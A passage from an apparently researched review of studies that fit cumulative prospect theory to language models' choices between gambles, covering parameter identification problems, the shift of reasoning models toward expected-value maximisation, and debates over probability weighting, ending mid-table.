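A bigger prize would not help, because with this value function the CE of a prize-or-nothing gamble is the same fraction of the prize at every size. Other probabilities do help, as the last two columns show, but only if the weighting formula is right. As a fraction of the prize, these CEs depend only on *w*⁺(*p*)^(1/α), so for any α, a different weighting curve could produce the same CEs. To separate α from the weighting curve without relying on the formula, researchers need gambles that also pay something in the worse case, like those in series 1 and 2.

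Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that gambles with even odds probably do not capture all of a model's risk attitude. They report certainty equivalents and do not fit any version of prospect theory, partly because earlier studies do not support a single stable utility function for language models.

### Gambles with only losses cannot separate loss aversion from reliability

Suppose a chooser must either lose $35 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing $100. With the 1992 medians for β and δ, the sure loss is better by 3.28λ units of value. The logistic rule multiplies this difference by θ, so the probability of taking the sure loss depends only on the product of λ and θ. A loss-averse chooser with λ = 2.25 and θ = 0.1 takes the sure loss 68% of the time, as does a chooser with no loss aversion (λ = 1) and θ = 0.225.

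If the chooser is equally reliable with gains and with losses, adding gambles that contain only gains solves the problem, because those gambles determine θ, and λ then follows from the product θλ. Otherwise, someone who answers more consistently when money is at risk will look loss-averse. Marks and Vollberg therefore treat λ as a measure of loss aversion only in mixed gambles.

The gambles in Ge and colleagues' study involve either gains or losses, never both. They fitted two versions of prospect theory to them. One has a λ and a single θ, and the other drops λ and has separate θs for gains and losses. Both use one exponent for gains and losses, written here as α. For the human participants, the two versions gave these results:

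| Version | α | γ | λ | θ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ and a single θ | 0.04 | 0.13 | 66 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Separate θs | 0.87 | 0.79 | none | 96 for gains, 0.01 for losses | 0.004 |

One version describes people with extreme risk aversion and extreme loss aversion. The other describes people with a nearly straight value function who choose between losses almost at random. The two versions have the same error to three decimal places, although the predictions of the version with separate θs correlate somewhat better with people's choices (0.79 against 0.67).

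Ge and colleagues think the discrepancy probably arises because the data confound λ with θ. The search limits must also have contributed. Without mixed gambles, the two versions are the same model in different notation, since the θ for losses is λ times the θ for gains. Writing the second row in the first row's notation requires a λ of about 0.0001, but the search could not go below 0.01, so it could not reach that solution.

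The estimated values are hard to believe. At γ = 0.13, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.0110 and a 33% chance has a weight of 0.0088, which implies that people would prefer a 10% chance of a prize to a 33% chance of the same prize. Babula and Park (2025) point out in *Parameter Interactions in Cumulative Prospect Theory in Relation to Probability Weighting* that Tversky and Kahneman's formula can give a larger probability a smaller weight whenever γ is below about 0.28.

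### Parameters also interact in human data

Better gambles reduce these problems but do not remove them. Babula and Park gave 70 students in Gdańsk 160 decisions each, with real money at stake, using gambles that included gains, losses and mixtures of the two. They then fitted two versions of the theory. The standard version accumulates the probabilities of losses from the worst outcome upwards, and their alternative accumulates them from the best outcome downwards.

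In theory, this change should affect only the weighting function for losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's one-parameter formula, however, the median λ was 0.50 in the standard version and 0.96 in the alternative. A λ of 0.50 would mean that losses count half as much as gains, and a λ of 0.96 would mean that they count about the same. The standard version predicted 69% of choices correctly and the alternative 67%, so the fit gave little reason to choose between them.

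The one-parameter weighting function was too rigid to fit the change, so the estimate of λ shifted instead. When Babula and Park used a two-parameter function, the median λ was 1.05 in the standard version and 1.02 in the alternative. This contradicts Stott's advice to limit interactions by keeping the functions simple. A researcher who compares a model's λ with a human benchmark should therefore fit both with the same formulas.

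Babula and Park also describe a study by Stefan Zeisberger and colleagues, who tested whether people's preferences stay stable over time. They found that apparently different sets of parameters can imply similar preferences. If the parameters estimated for a model change after an update, that is therefore weak evidence that its behaviour has changed, unless the new values also predict different choices.

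### A model that always gives the same answer

θ is estimated from how inconsistently a model chooses. If the model always takes the option with the higher value, the fit keeps improving as θ rises, and the search stops only at the upper limit set for θ. Many values of α and γ then fit almost perfectly, because they only have to give the chosen option the higher value in each choice.

Ge and colleagues used three basic pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses:

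- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

Their estimates for GPT-5.1 were α = 0.87 and γ = 0.81. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model trained to reason before answering, they were α = 1.33 and γ = 1.16. Both models had a θ of 1,000 for gains, the maximum, and both fits had a correlation of 1.00 with the model's choices. Read literally, the parameters describe one cautious model and one that likes risk. Yet both sets of values favour the option with the better EV in every pair, whether the amounts are gains or losses. They disagree only about gambles that the study did not include:

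| Parameters | CE of an 80% chance of $5,000 | CE of a 50% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (α = 0.87, γ = 0.81) | $3,520 | $44 |
| Expected value (α = 1, γ = 1) | $4,000 | $50 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (α = 1.33, γ = 1.16) | $4,320 | $59 |

A certain $3,500 is below all three certainty equivalents in the first column, so all three rows predict the same choice. An offer of $3,800 would separate GPT-5.1's parameters from the other two, and $4,200 would separate Olmo's.

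The limit on θ may have produced Olmo's apparent taste for risk. If each pair is scaled so that its larger prize is 1, then at θ = 1,000 the EV row predicts the right choice in the closest pair with a probability of 97%, and Olmo's parameters predict it with 99.6%. Once θ reaches its limit, the search can still improve the fit by bending the curves until the options' values are further apart, so a model that maximised EV could end up with Olmo's parameters.

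The bootstrap did not reveal the problem. For GPT-5.1, Ge and colleagues estimate α at 0.87, but their 95% bootstrap interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35 and excludes that estimate. The simulated choices hardly varied, so nearly all the refits gave similar values, which were close to Olmo's. Ge and colleagues warn that the parameters may be poorly identified and recommend broad qualitative comparisons over exact values.

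### Expected value is a special case of the theory

If α, β, γ, δ and λ all equal 1, cumulative prospect theory values every gamble at its expected value (EV). With θ free, it can therefore fit an EV maximiser's choices at least as well as EV theory can. A near-perfect fit to those choices is not evidence for the features that distinguish prospect theory from EV theory.

McFadden's pseudo-*R*² can't detect this, because it compares the theory with random choice, which an expected-value maximiser easily beats. The relevant comparison is with expected value plus a θ. Ge and colleagues fitted that simpler model, but they report only its θ and no measure of fit to compare with the full theory's.

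Babula and Park compare theories of different complexity using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each parameter, so an extra one is worthwhile only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Repeated sampling weakens this safeguard. With 8,960 choices, an average log-likelihood gain of 0.001 per choice adds up to about 9, enough to justify several more parameters, even if the gain comes from one odd pair of gambles that the model saw 256 times.

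### What a sound design needs

Researchers can predict many of these failures before querying a model by running a parameter recovery test. They simulate choosers with known parameters, put them through the planned gambles and check whether the fit returns the right values. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, ran such tests on a related theory in which the chooser's beliefs about the odds are also unknown. The fits recovered θ well, but changes in the estimated beliefs could offset changes in the estimated utilities. Adding gambles with stated odds made the utilities identifiable in principle, but it narrowed their intervals by less than 1% when the total number of choices stayed the same.

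Helzner also checked whether the intervals for single parameters contained the true values as often as they should. They did, even where the data provided little information about beliefs and utilities jointly. Intervals that pass this check can still be too wide to use, so researchers need to check their width as well.

The gambles should cover many probabilities, from small to large, and some should pay a positive amount even in the worse case. Estimating λ requires mixed gambles, which should also vary in probability. Series 3 uses only even odds, so its estimate of λ depends on how the chooser weights a 50% chance of a gain relative to a 50% chance of a loss. Wang and colleagues assume that the two weights are equal. With the 1992 medians, the loss has about 8% more weight, so ignoring the difference would overstate loss aversion.

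For models that rarely vary their answers, it would be more useful to spend the budget on closely spaced offers than on repeating the same ones. These should include offers at which the rival sets of parameters predict different choices, like the $3,800 and $4,200 above.

Finally, researchers should set aside some gambles before fitting and use them to test the predictions. Setting aside repetitions of the same gambles would mostly test whether the model makes the same choices again. Researchers should also test expected value and expected utility, each with a θ, on the gambles they set aside. If either predicts the new choices as well as the full theory does, the estimates of λ and γ have not improved the prediction of what the agent will do.

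## Whether language models choose in the pattern the theory describes

Cumulative prospect theory describes people's choices with a curved value function (α and β below 1), loss aversion (λ above 1), and too much weight on small probabilities (γ and δ below 1). A language model shares this pattern if the theory predicts its choices well and its fitted parameters fall on the same side of 1 as people's. Few of the tested models meet both conditions. Models trained to reason step by step mostly pick the option with the higher expected value (EV), and the theory predicts the other models' choices only roughly.

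### The first fits

Early evidence suggested that language models shared human biases. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* recounts that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 problems from the psychology literature and found that it preferred sure outcomes, overweighted rare ones and changed its answers depending on how a problem was framed. But GPT-3's training data may have contained those problems along with the usual answers. Fitting the theory to a model's choices across dozens of gambles is a stricter test, because one set of parameters has to account for all of them.

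In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine models on 56 gambles, collecting 100 answers per question. They first checked whether each model switched consistently between a gamble and sure amounts. For example, a model that accepts $40 in place of a gamble should also accept $50. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. The other seven, which included Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and three sizes of Llama 2, gave no usable certainty equivalents (CEs), so the researchers could not fit risk attitudes for them.

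Even the two models that passed resembled people only in some ways. For gains, neither distorted probabilities, and both were less risk-averse than people. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities more than people do and took risks to avoid a loss, as people often do, whereas GPT-4 was risk-averse. GPT-4 Turbo was also unreliable with losses, and sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy called for.

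In the same year, other researchers fitted the theory to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro and reported a pattern closer to that of humans. The models were generally averse to risk and losses and tended to overweight small probabilities, though to very different degrees. Both studies tested GPT-4 Turbo, so differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* found problems with Ross and colleagues' method. That method offered a model seven sure amounts, with wider gaps between the larger ones, and then a finer set around the point where the model switched between the gamble and the sure amount. The wide gaps made the certainty equivalents of large gambles imprecise, and GPT-4o often misjudged the size of the sure amounts when a gamble had a negative expected value. Asking GPT-4o to state its certainty equivalent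 directly gave more stable results, and by this measure it was rational and risk-neutral.

That result covers one model and may be partly due to the wording of the question. "What sure amount is this gamble worth?" sounds like a request to calculate the expected value, which a model might do even if it wouldn't choose that way.

### Fits to models that could not calculate

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for choices, with 256 answers to each of their 35 pairs of gambles. The theory met both of their standards of fit for five of seven models:

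| Model | α | γ | Mean absolute error | Pseudo-*R*² | Met both standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.332 | 0.092 | no |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.155 | 0.132 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 3.65 | 0.047 | 0.116 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.257 | 0.067 | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.161 | 0.225 | yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 2.89 | 0.115 | 0.206 | yes |
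| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.134 | 0.225 | yes |

The people in the original experiment had an α of 0.67, a γ of 0.69 and a loss aversion of 2.6. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-Mini fit the theory acceptably, but their γ was far above 1, so they gave small chances too little weight instead of too much. Only Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined an acceptable fit with α and γ below 1 and loss aversion above 1, as in people, though their loss aversion was much weaker, at 1.2 and 1.5.

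Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more as prospect theory predicts. The Qwen models only partly support this, since the 7B and 32B versions met the standards but the 14B version did not. Although the theory described the 7B version's choices with very little error, this result is less impressive than it seems, because the low pseudo-*R*² means that the model had only weak preferences to describe.

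The results for GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash need a different caution, because Wang and colleagues told these two models not to calculate expected values. That instruction makes sense if the aim is to see what risk attitude a model shows without arithmetic. But if a model would normally calculate, the fit describes a method it uses only because of the instruction. An agent that manages someone's savings will not usually have such an instruction.

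Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Its α was 0.50 under the ban but 0.93 in the study by Ge and colleagues, who did not restrict how models reasoned. The difference cannot be attributed entirely to the ban, because the gambles also differed and Wang and colleagues fixed choice sensitivity (θ) at 1, which can make an inconsistent model look cautious. Running the same 35 pairs with and without the ban would show how much the ban itself changes α.

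Wang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to answer without reasoning, so no such ban was lifted, but its parameters changed even more. Its γ was 3.65 in their study and 0.75 in Ge and colleagues'. The model would nearly ignore a 10% chance at the first value, treating it as about 0.03%, but overweight it at the second, treating it as about 16%.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared 20 language models with each other, with 360 people in the United States, and with an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. They found that the models fall into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Reasoning models are trained to work through problems step by step before they answer, while conversational models are mostly trained to reply directly.

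The three basic pairs of gambles appeared as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three kinds of request for an explanation. Some versions replaced the stated odds with a history of past payoffs. These variations produced 324 questions, and each model answered each question ten times. Ge and colleagues calculated the correlation between one chooser's answers and another's across the questions. A correlation of 1 means the answers moved together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

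The leading reasoning models in the study, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value maximiser. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with human choices, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational models.

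People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the EV maximiser's, partly because of the gambles used. In one pair, a 33% chance of 100 has an EV of 33, and a 34% chance of 96 has an EV of 32.64. The EV maximiser always takes the first option, although the difference is only about 1%. Someone who treats the two as equal loses almost nothing on average but scores badly on this measure. The correlation therefore shows whether a chooser follows the EV calculation exactly, but is a poor guide to how much money the chooser would give up.

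Ge and colleagues also treat the 360 people as if they were one person. If 60% of them always take one option and 40% always take the other, the group looks indecisive even though every member is certain. A model's answers are repeated samples from one system, so part of the gap between models and people comes from comparing a single system with a group.

When Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the questions with stated odds, its predictions correlated at 0.96 or more with the choices of the three reasoning models, and at between 0.55 and 0.87 with those of the conversational models. The typical error was about 6 percentage points for people and between 12 and 23 for the conversational models, which supposedly resemble people more than the reasoning models do.

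### What makes a model follow expected value

To find out what separates the groups, Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version:

| Model | Version | θ for gains | θ for losses | Correlation between theory and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | conversational | 57 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematical | 1,000 | 403 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | conversational | 56 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
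| Qwen3-30B | reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Olmo-3-7B | conversational | 215 | 121 | 0.73 |
| Olmo-3-7B | reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

In each pair, the version trained in mathematical reasoning chose far more consistently and much more like an expected-value maximiser. The two versions are the same size, so scale does not explain the gap. Ge and colleagues conclude that mathematical training is the key difference.

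The Allen Institute for AI published versions of its Olmo models from several stages of training, which makes it possible to see when the difference appears. The reasoning version already had a correlation of 1.00 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the later stages had no systematic effect. The institute made the conversational version by training that early reasoning version further, but the conversational version's correlation after supervised fine-tuning was only 0.80. Training in reasoning may therefore not be enough to keep the correlation high if later training teaches the model to reply directly.

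The comparison also doesn't show whether the training affects choices directly or by leading a model to reason more before it answers. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation did not make them maximise expected value, and often moved them further from doing so than asking for a single sentence did. But the prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate answers that gave the choice first from those that gave the explanation first.

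Results from Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that working out the answer matters. They asked the same models to answer either directly or after explaining their thinking, and the older OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when they explained first. Those models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. Neither change involves new training, and both make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the offer.

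### The trend towards risk neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues traced the change through fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, using a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. Among the full-size models, the average CE rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. The average for nano, the smallest size, fell from 8.97 in the first generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4 before recovering. By GPT-5.6, every size was within about half a token of risk neutrality.

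The risk-neutral certainty equivalent (CE) is 9.5 instead of 10 because the sure amounts were whole numbers of tokens and the newest models took the sure amount when the two options tied at 10. A risk-neutral model that gambled on the tie would have a CE of 10.5, and one that chose at random would have a CE of about 10. Mikaelson and colleagues call GPT-4.1 mini risk-seeking because its CE was 10.02, but it may have broken ties differently from the newest models.

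The same whole-number steps make "risk-neutral" an imprecise label here. A model whose true CE is 9.1 tokens would also choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens and refuse it for a sure 10, so a reading of 9.5 is compatible with any risk premium from 0% to almost 10%. In a separate experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues interpret a similar half-step gap between the CE and the EV as mild risk aversion. Their dollar gambles used finer steps (2.5% of the EV), and GPT-5.6 Sol was still neutral when the EV was $10. But that prompt stated the EV, so the model didn't need to calculate it.

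Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether older models were cautious because they couldn't do the arithmetic. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, mostly on realistic scenarios such as choosing a crop or a medical treatment. They collected 13,538 answers in which a model had picked the option with the lower expected value, and had two other language models classify the reasons given.

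Most of the older models calculated the expected value correctly and then chose against it. Outside the GLM family, miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 prioritized the details of the story over the numbers more often than any of the newer models. For instance, a model might calculate that a new crop had the higher average yield but still recommend the familiar one because of what a failed harvest would mean for farmers.

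Among the answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the story and went straight to the calculation was higher for newer models in all seven families. It rose most for OpenAI's models, from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. On this account, newer models have become more willing to act on the result of the calculation, rather than having learned to do it.

The account is weakest for OpenAI's models, which showed the trend in the token gamble. GPT-4o stated an EV in only 52% of the answers that went against it, whereas most models did so at least 93% of the time. Across all answers, the share that stated an EV rose from 54% for GPT-4o to 94% for GPT-5.6. So OpenAI's models probably came to calculate EV more often and to follow the calculation more closely. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

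The token gamble also has no story that could influence the choice more than the numbers, so the scenarios can't fully explain why GPT-4.1 undervalued it. Older models became more neutral when the format made the calculation easier, which is more relevant evidence.

The trend has exceptions. The newer model departed from expected value less often than the older one in six of the seven families, but GLM-5.2 did so more often than GLM-4.6. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and it often disregarded the higher expected value after mentioning it in its reasoning.

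### Expected value with noise

The simplest alternative to prospect theory is that a model prefers the option with the higher expected value but sometimes picks the other one. Prospect theory adds little to this explanation for reasoning models, because always picking the higher expected value, a rule with no fitted parameters, already matches most of their choices.

Conversational models are harder to explain, but α and γ do not seem to distinguish them from reasoning models. In Ge and colleagues' fits, DeepSeek-R1 had an α of 0.86 and a γ of 0.81, and its conversational counterpart had 0.86 and 0.82. They differed much more in θ for gains, which was 832 for the reasoning model and 181 for the conversational one. People had similar values of α and γ, at 0.87 and 0.79. These values may be so close, even though the models and people choose differently, because the three pairs of gambles leave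 the parameters poorly identified.

Part of what the theories leave unexplained is systematic. Conversational models usually gave the same answer when Ge and colleagues repeated a question, but often changed it when the options appeared in the other order. Neither expected value nor prospect theory has a term for the order of the options, so both count its effect as random error.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 allow a direct comparison, because they took part in both Ge and colleagues' study and the token gamble. We can use the parameters from the one to predict the results of the other:

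| Model | Token reading predicted by fitted prospect theory | Token reading predicted by EV | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | below 5 | 9.5 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.29 |

GPT-5.1's parameters imply a certainty equivalent of 8.7 tokens, so the model should choose the gamble over a sure 8 tokens but not over a sure 9. GPT-4.1's parameters imply a certainty equivalent of 4.8 tokens, which is below the smallest sure offer. Expected value came closer for both models. The test was small and used different prompts, and a fit to more varied gambles might have done better, but the result shows that the extra parameters can make predictions worse.

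EV with noise also fails to describe GPT-4.1's choices. Random errors make a model's switch from the gamble to the sure amount more gradual, but they don't move the midpoint from about 10 tokens to 7.57, so explaining GPT-4.1's choices requires some account of risk aversion. Marks and Vollberg's fits likewise suggest that EV is not enough for every model, though gambles at even odds cannot show whether probability weighting was responsible.

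### Average return against risk

An alternative explanation for caution is that models trade average return against the spread of returns. Buchanan and Foster estimated this trade-off for their twelve models with the formula

*V* = *μ* − *b*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return in percent, *σ* is its standard deviation and *b* is the penalty for risk. If *b* is 0, the model simply takes the higher expected return. The estimates ran from 0.0031 to 0.0114.

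Risk aversion of this size can still lead to the riskier choice. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The formula ranks the safer portfolio higher only if *b* is above 7/419, or about 0.017. All twelve models have a lower *b*, so the formula predicts that they would all favour the riskier portfolio.

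The formula fitted well. For the seven open models, it explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly the model's internal scores favoured one portfolio over the other. The fit was looser for the five closed models, for which Buchanan and Foster had only sampled answers. The pseudo-*R*² for these models ranged from 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, all twelve models favoured it.

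These models answered with a single letter and had no chance to reason, but each prompt stated the expected returns, so maximising expected value only required picking the larger number. An inability to do the arithmetic therefore can't explain their caution. They may instead have learned from financial writing that investors should care about volatility. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are close to risk-neutral on bare gambles, also became strongly risk-averse when Mikaelson and colleagues asked them to choose a fund for teachers' pensions.

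The good fit does not show that this formula beats prospect theory. A portfolio described only by its average and standard deviation has no stated probabilities to distort, so the menus give prospect theory's weighting function nothing to work on. To compare the theories, researchers need gambles with the same average and spread but different shapes:

| Gamble | EV | Standard deviation | CE from the 1992 medians |
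|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $200, otherwise $100 | $110 | $30 | $118 |
| 90% chance of $120, otherwise $20 | $110 | $30 | $89 |

Buchanan and Foster's formula and expected value both value the two gambles equally, whatever the size of *b*. A person with the median parameters from 1992 would strongly prefer the first, because overweighting a 10% chance makes the first gamble's large prize more attractive and the second's poor outcome more worrying. If a language model consistently chose the first gamble, neither the formula nor expected value could explain it, though expected utility with the right curvature could. Varying the probabilities would show whether the preference came from probability weighting or from curvature.

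None of these studies has fitted prospect theory to the later models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The newest OpenAI model with fitted parameters is GPT-5.1. The evidence on the later models consists of choices at even odds, which do not show how these models treat a small chance of a large gain or loss.

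## Probability weighting, and where it fails for AI agents

Cumulative prospect theory assumes that a chooser converts known probabilities into decision weights using two fixed curves, one for gains and one for losses. A 10% chance of the best prize gets the same weight whether the prize is $10 or $10,000, regardless of how the chooser learned the odds. If this held for an AI agent, a deployer could measure the curves on simple gambles and use them to predict what the agent would do about a 2% chance of a loan default. The assumption is disputed even for people, and changes in wording or format appear to alter the fitted curves for several language models.

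### Whether people have such a curve

In cumulative prospect theory, an outcome's weight also depends on its rank. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested this directly in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. One gamble offered a 40% chance of a prize *X*, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. They raised the $24 to $29 and asked how much of the $18 people would give up in return.

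When *X* is $30 or more, the $24 is the second-best outcome, and the 1992 median curve gives it a weight of 0.164. When *X* is between $19 and $23, the $24 is the best outcome and its weight is 0.318. The curve therefore predicts that people will give up almost twice as much in the second case. On average they gave up $4.34 in the first case and $4.32 in the second. Across three versions with different odds, the amount changed by at most about 3%, whereas standard estimates of the curve implied changes of 22% to 46%.

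A nearly straight curve would explain this result, but the same people reacted to changes in the probabilities as if their curve were bent. Bernheim and Sprenger concluded that weights depend on probability, as in the 1979 theory, and not on rank. Under that theory, splitting a prize into two almost equal ones should make a gamble more attractive, but in a further experiment it made the gamble less attractive. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because such gambles are harder to understand.

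Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* that the experiment had measured shortcuts instead of preferences. Wakker (2023) developed the objection in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*. A $5 change may not be worth careful thought when people have hundreds of choices to make, and they could ignore *X* because it was the same in both options. An earlier experiment with changes of at least €20 had mostly supported rank dependence, although it also found some violations.

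Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, had already repeated the test in seven versions with 697 participants. They multiplied the prizes by up to 16 and raised the $5 change to as much as $80. Overall, rank still changed the answers by no more than about 3%. In the version with a $20 change and real payments, the answers differed by about 14%, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. These results weaken the objection about small stakes, although only one participant in 20 was paid in the $20 version and nobody was paid in the $80 one. The two sides still disagree, and Wakker (2024) accused Bernheim and Sprenger's 2023 reply of fallacies and miscitations.

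*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) questions whether the curve has anything to do with risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is $2.50. They valued the two in nearly the same way, with the fourfold pattern and loss aversion in both. Participants who showed these patterns strongly in the mirrors also tended to show them in the lotteries. Because the mirrors involve no risk, Oprea attributes much of the pattern to the difficulty of valuing complicated options.

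In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and their answers favoured plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as in previous studies. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea responded that excluding these participants removes the pattern in the mirrors from the median answer but not from the mean, and that the median summarises these data poorly. One of the critics also objected, in a post on the blog Data Colada, that the original paper does not explain how complexity would produce the particular errors that prospect theory predicts.

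Mirrors, which pay a lottery's expected value with certainty, would be a useful control for language models. If a model values a certain payment of 10% of $25 at $4 instead of $2.50, it has trouble with the calculation, and a probability weighting curve fitted to its lottery choices would partly measure that trouble.

### What the fitted curves would mean

The curves fitted to language models do not all distort probabilities in the same direction. In the study by Wang and colleagues, γ ranges from 0.58 to 3.65. The table shows what a chance of winning $100 would be worth under some of these curves to an agent that values money in proportion to its amount.

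| Curve | 10% chance | 30% chance | 70% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (γ = 0.58) | $19 | $31 | $51 | $68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (γ = 0.87) | $13 | $32 | $67 | $86 |
| No distortion (γ = 1) | $10 | $30 | $70 | $90 |
| GPT-5-Mini (γ = 2.89) | $0.14 | $4 | $50 | $82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (γ = 3.65) | $0.03 | $2 | $38 | $76 |

An agent with Mistral's curve would overpay for long shots and undervalue good bets, as people tend to. An agent with GPT-5-Mini's curve would undervalue both, because at such a high γ the formula underweights every chance, including 90%. Because Wang and colleagues assume the same curve for gains and losses, this agent would pay no more than 14 cents to remove a 10% chance of losing $100. The study cannot confirm this, because its only losses came at even odds.

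Ge and colleagues found much less variation, with γ between 0.80 and 0.89 for six of their seven leading models, but their three pairs of gambles identify γ poorly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reported that models exaggerate probabilities, treating likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely. They adapted a psychological test in which a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, guesses the colour that hides the coin, and stakes between 5% and 95% of the points held so far. Leaving out a small preference for one colour, the fitted formula turns a share *r* of red boxes into the probability

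*r*^*k* / (*r*^*k* + (1 − *r*)^*k*),

where *k* = 1 means no distortion. The average *k* was between 4.3 and 5.0 for the five models and 2.9 for 120 people. At *k* = 5, a 60% chance becomes 88%, and at 2.9 it becomes about 77%. People therefore exaggerated in the same direction as the models, only less. The result is the opposite of the standard human curve, but not of what the people in this experiment did.

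A high *k* may not show distortion. The same formula gives both the player's estimate that the coin is in a red box and the probability that the player guesses red. A model that always guesses the more common colour, which is the best strategy, will therefore get a high *k* even if it does not distort the odds. All five models guessed the more common colour nearly every time.

The size of the stakes also does not show whether the models distort probabilities. Bets paid even money, so with six red boxes out of ten, each point staked on red returned 1.2 points on average. A risk-neutral player who judged the odds accurately would stake the maximum at every ratio of colours. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to this, staking around 90% throughout.

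### Odds given in words

An agent that reads company reports or medical notes will often see events described as "likely" or "unlikely" without a number. Wang and colleagues tested whether such words change a model's choices even after allowing for how the model interprets them. They asked each model to choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words, and raised the stated chance from 5% to 95% in ten-point steps. The stated chance at which the model chose the two options equally often is its interpretation of the word. The human figures below come from earlier research.

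| Reader | "highly likely" | "likely" | "possible" | "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 58% | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 65% | 55% | 3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 71% | 50% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 4% | 3% |

A reading of 3% or 4% means only that the model usually preferred a stated 5% chance, the lowest offered, to a chance described in words. Some readings contradict ordinary usage. For example, Qwen2.5-7B treated an "unlikely" win as four times as probable as a "likely" one. GPT-5-Mini's reading of "possible" may reflect an aversion to vague odds more than an interpretation of the word.

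The researchers then replaced the numerical probabilities in their 35 pairs of gambles with words for the five open models. For each model, they chose pairs of words whose readings, scaled to add up to 100%, came close to the original probabilities, then refitted the theory using the scaled readings. If the models had treated the words like numbers, γ and λ should have stayed about the same. The table compares the original gambles with the version that used words in both options. The second column shows the scaled reading of the words that replaced "10%".

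| Model | Words for "10%" | γ, numbers | γ, words | λ, numbers | λ, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 0.75 | 1.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
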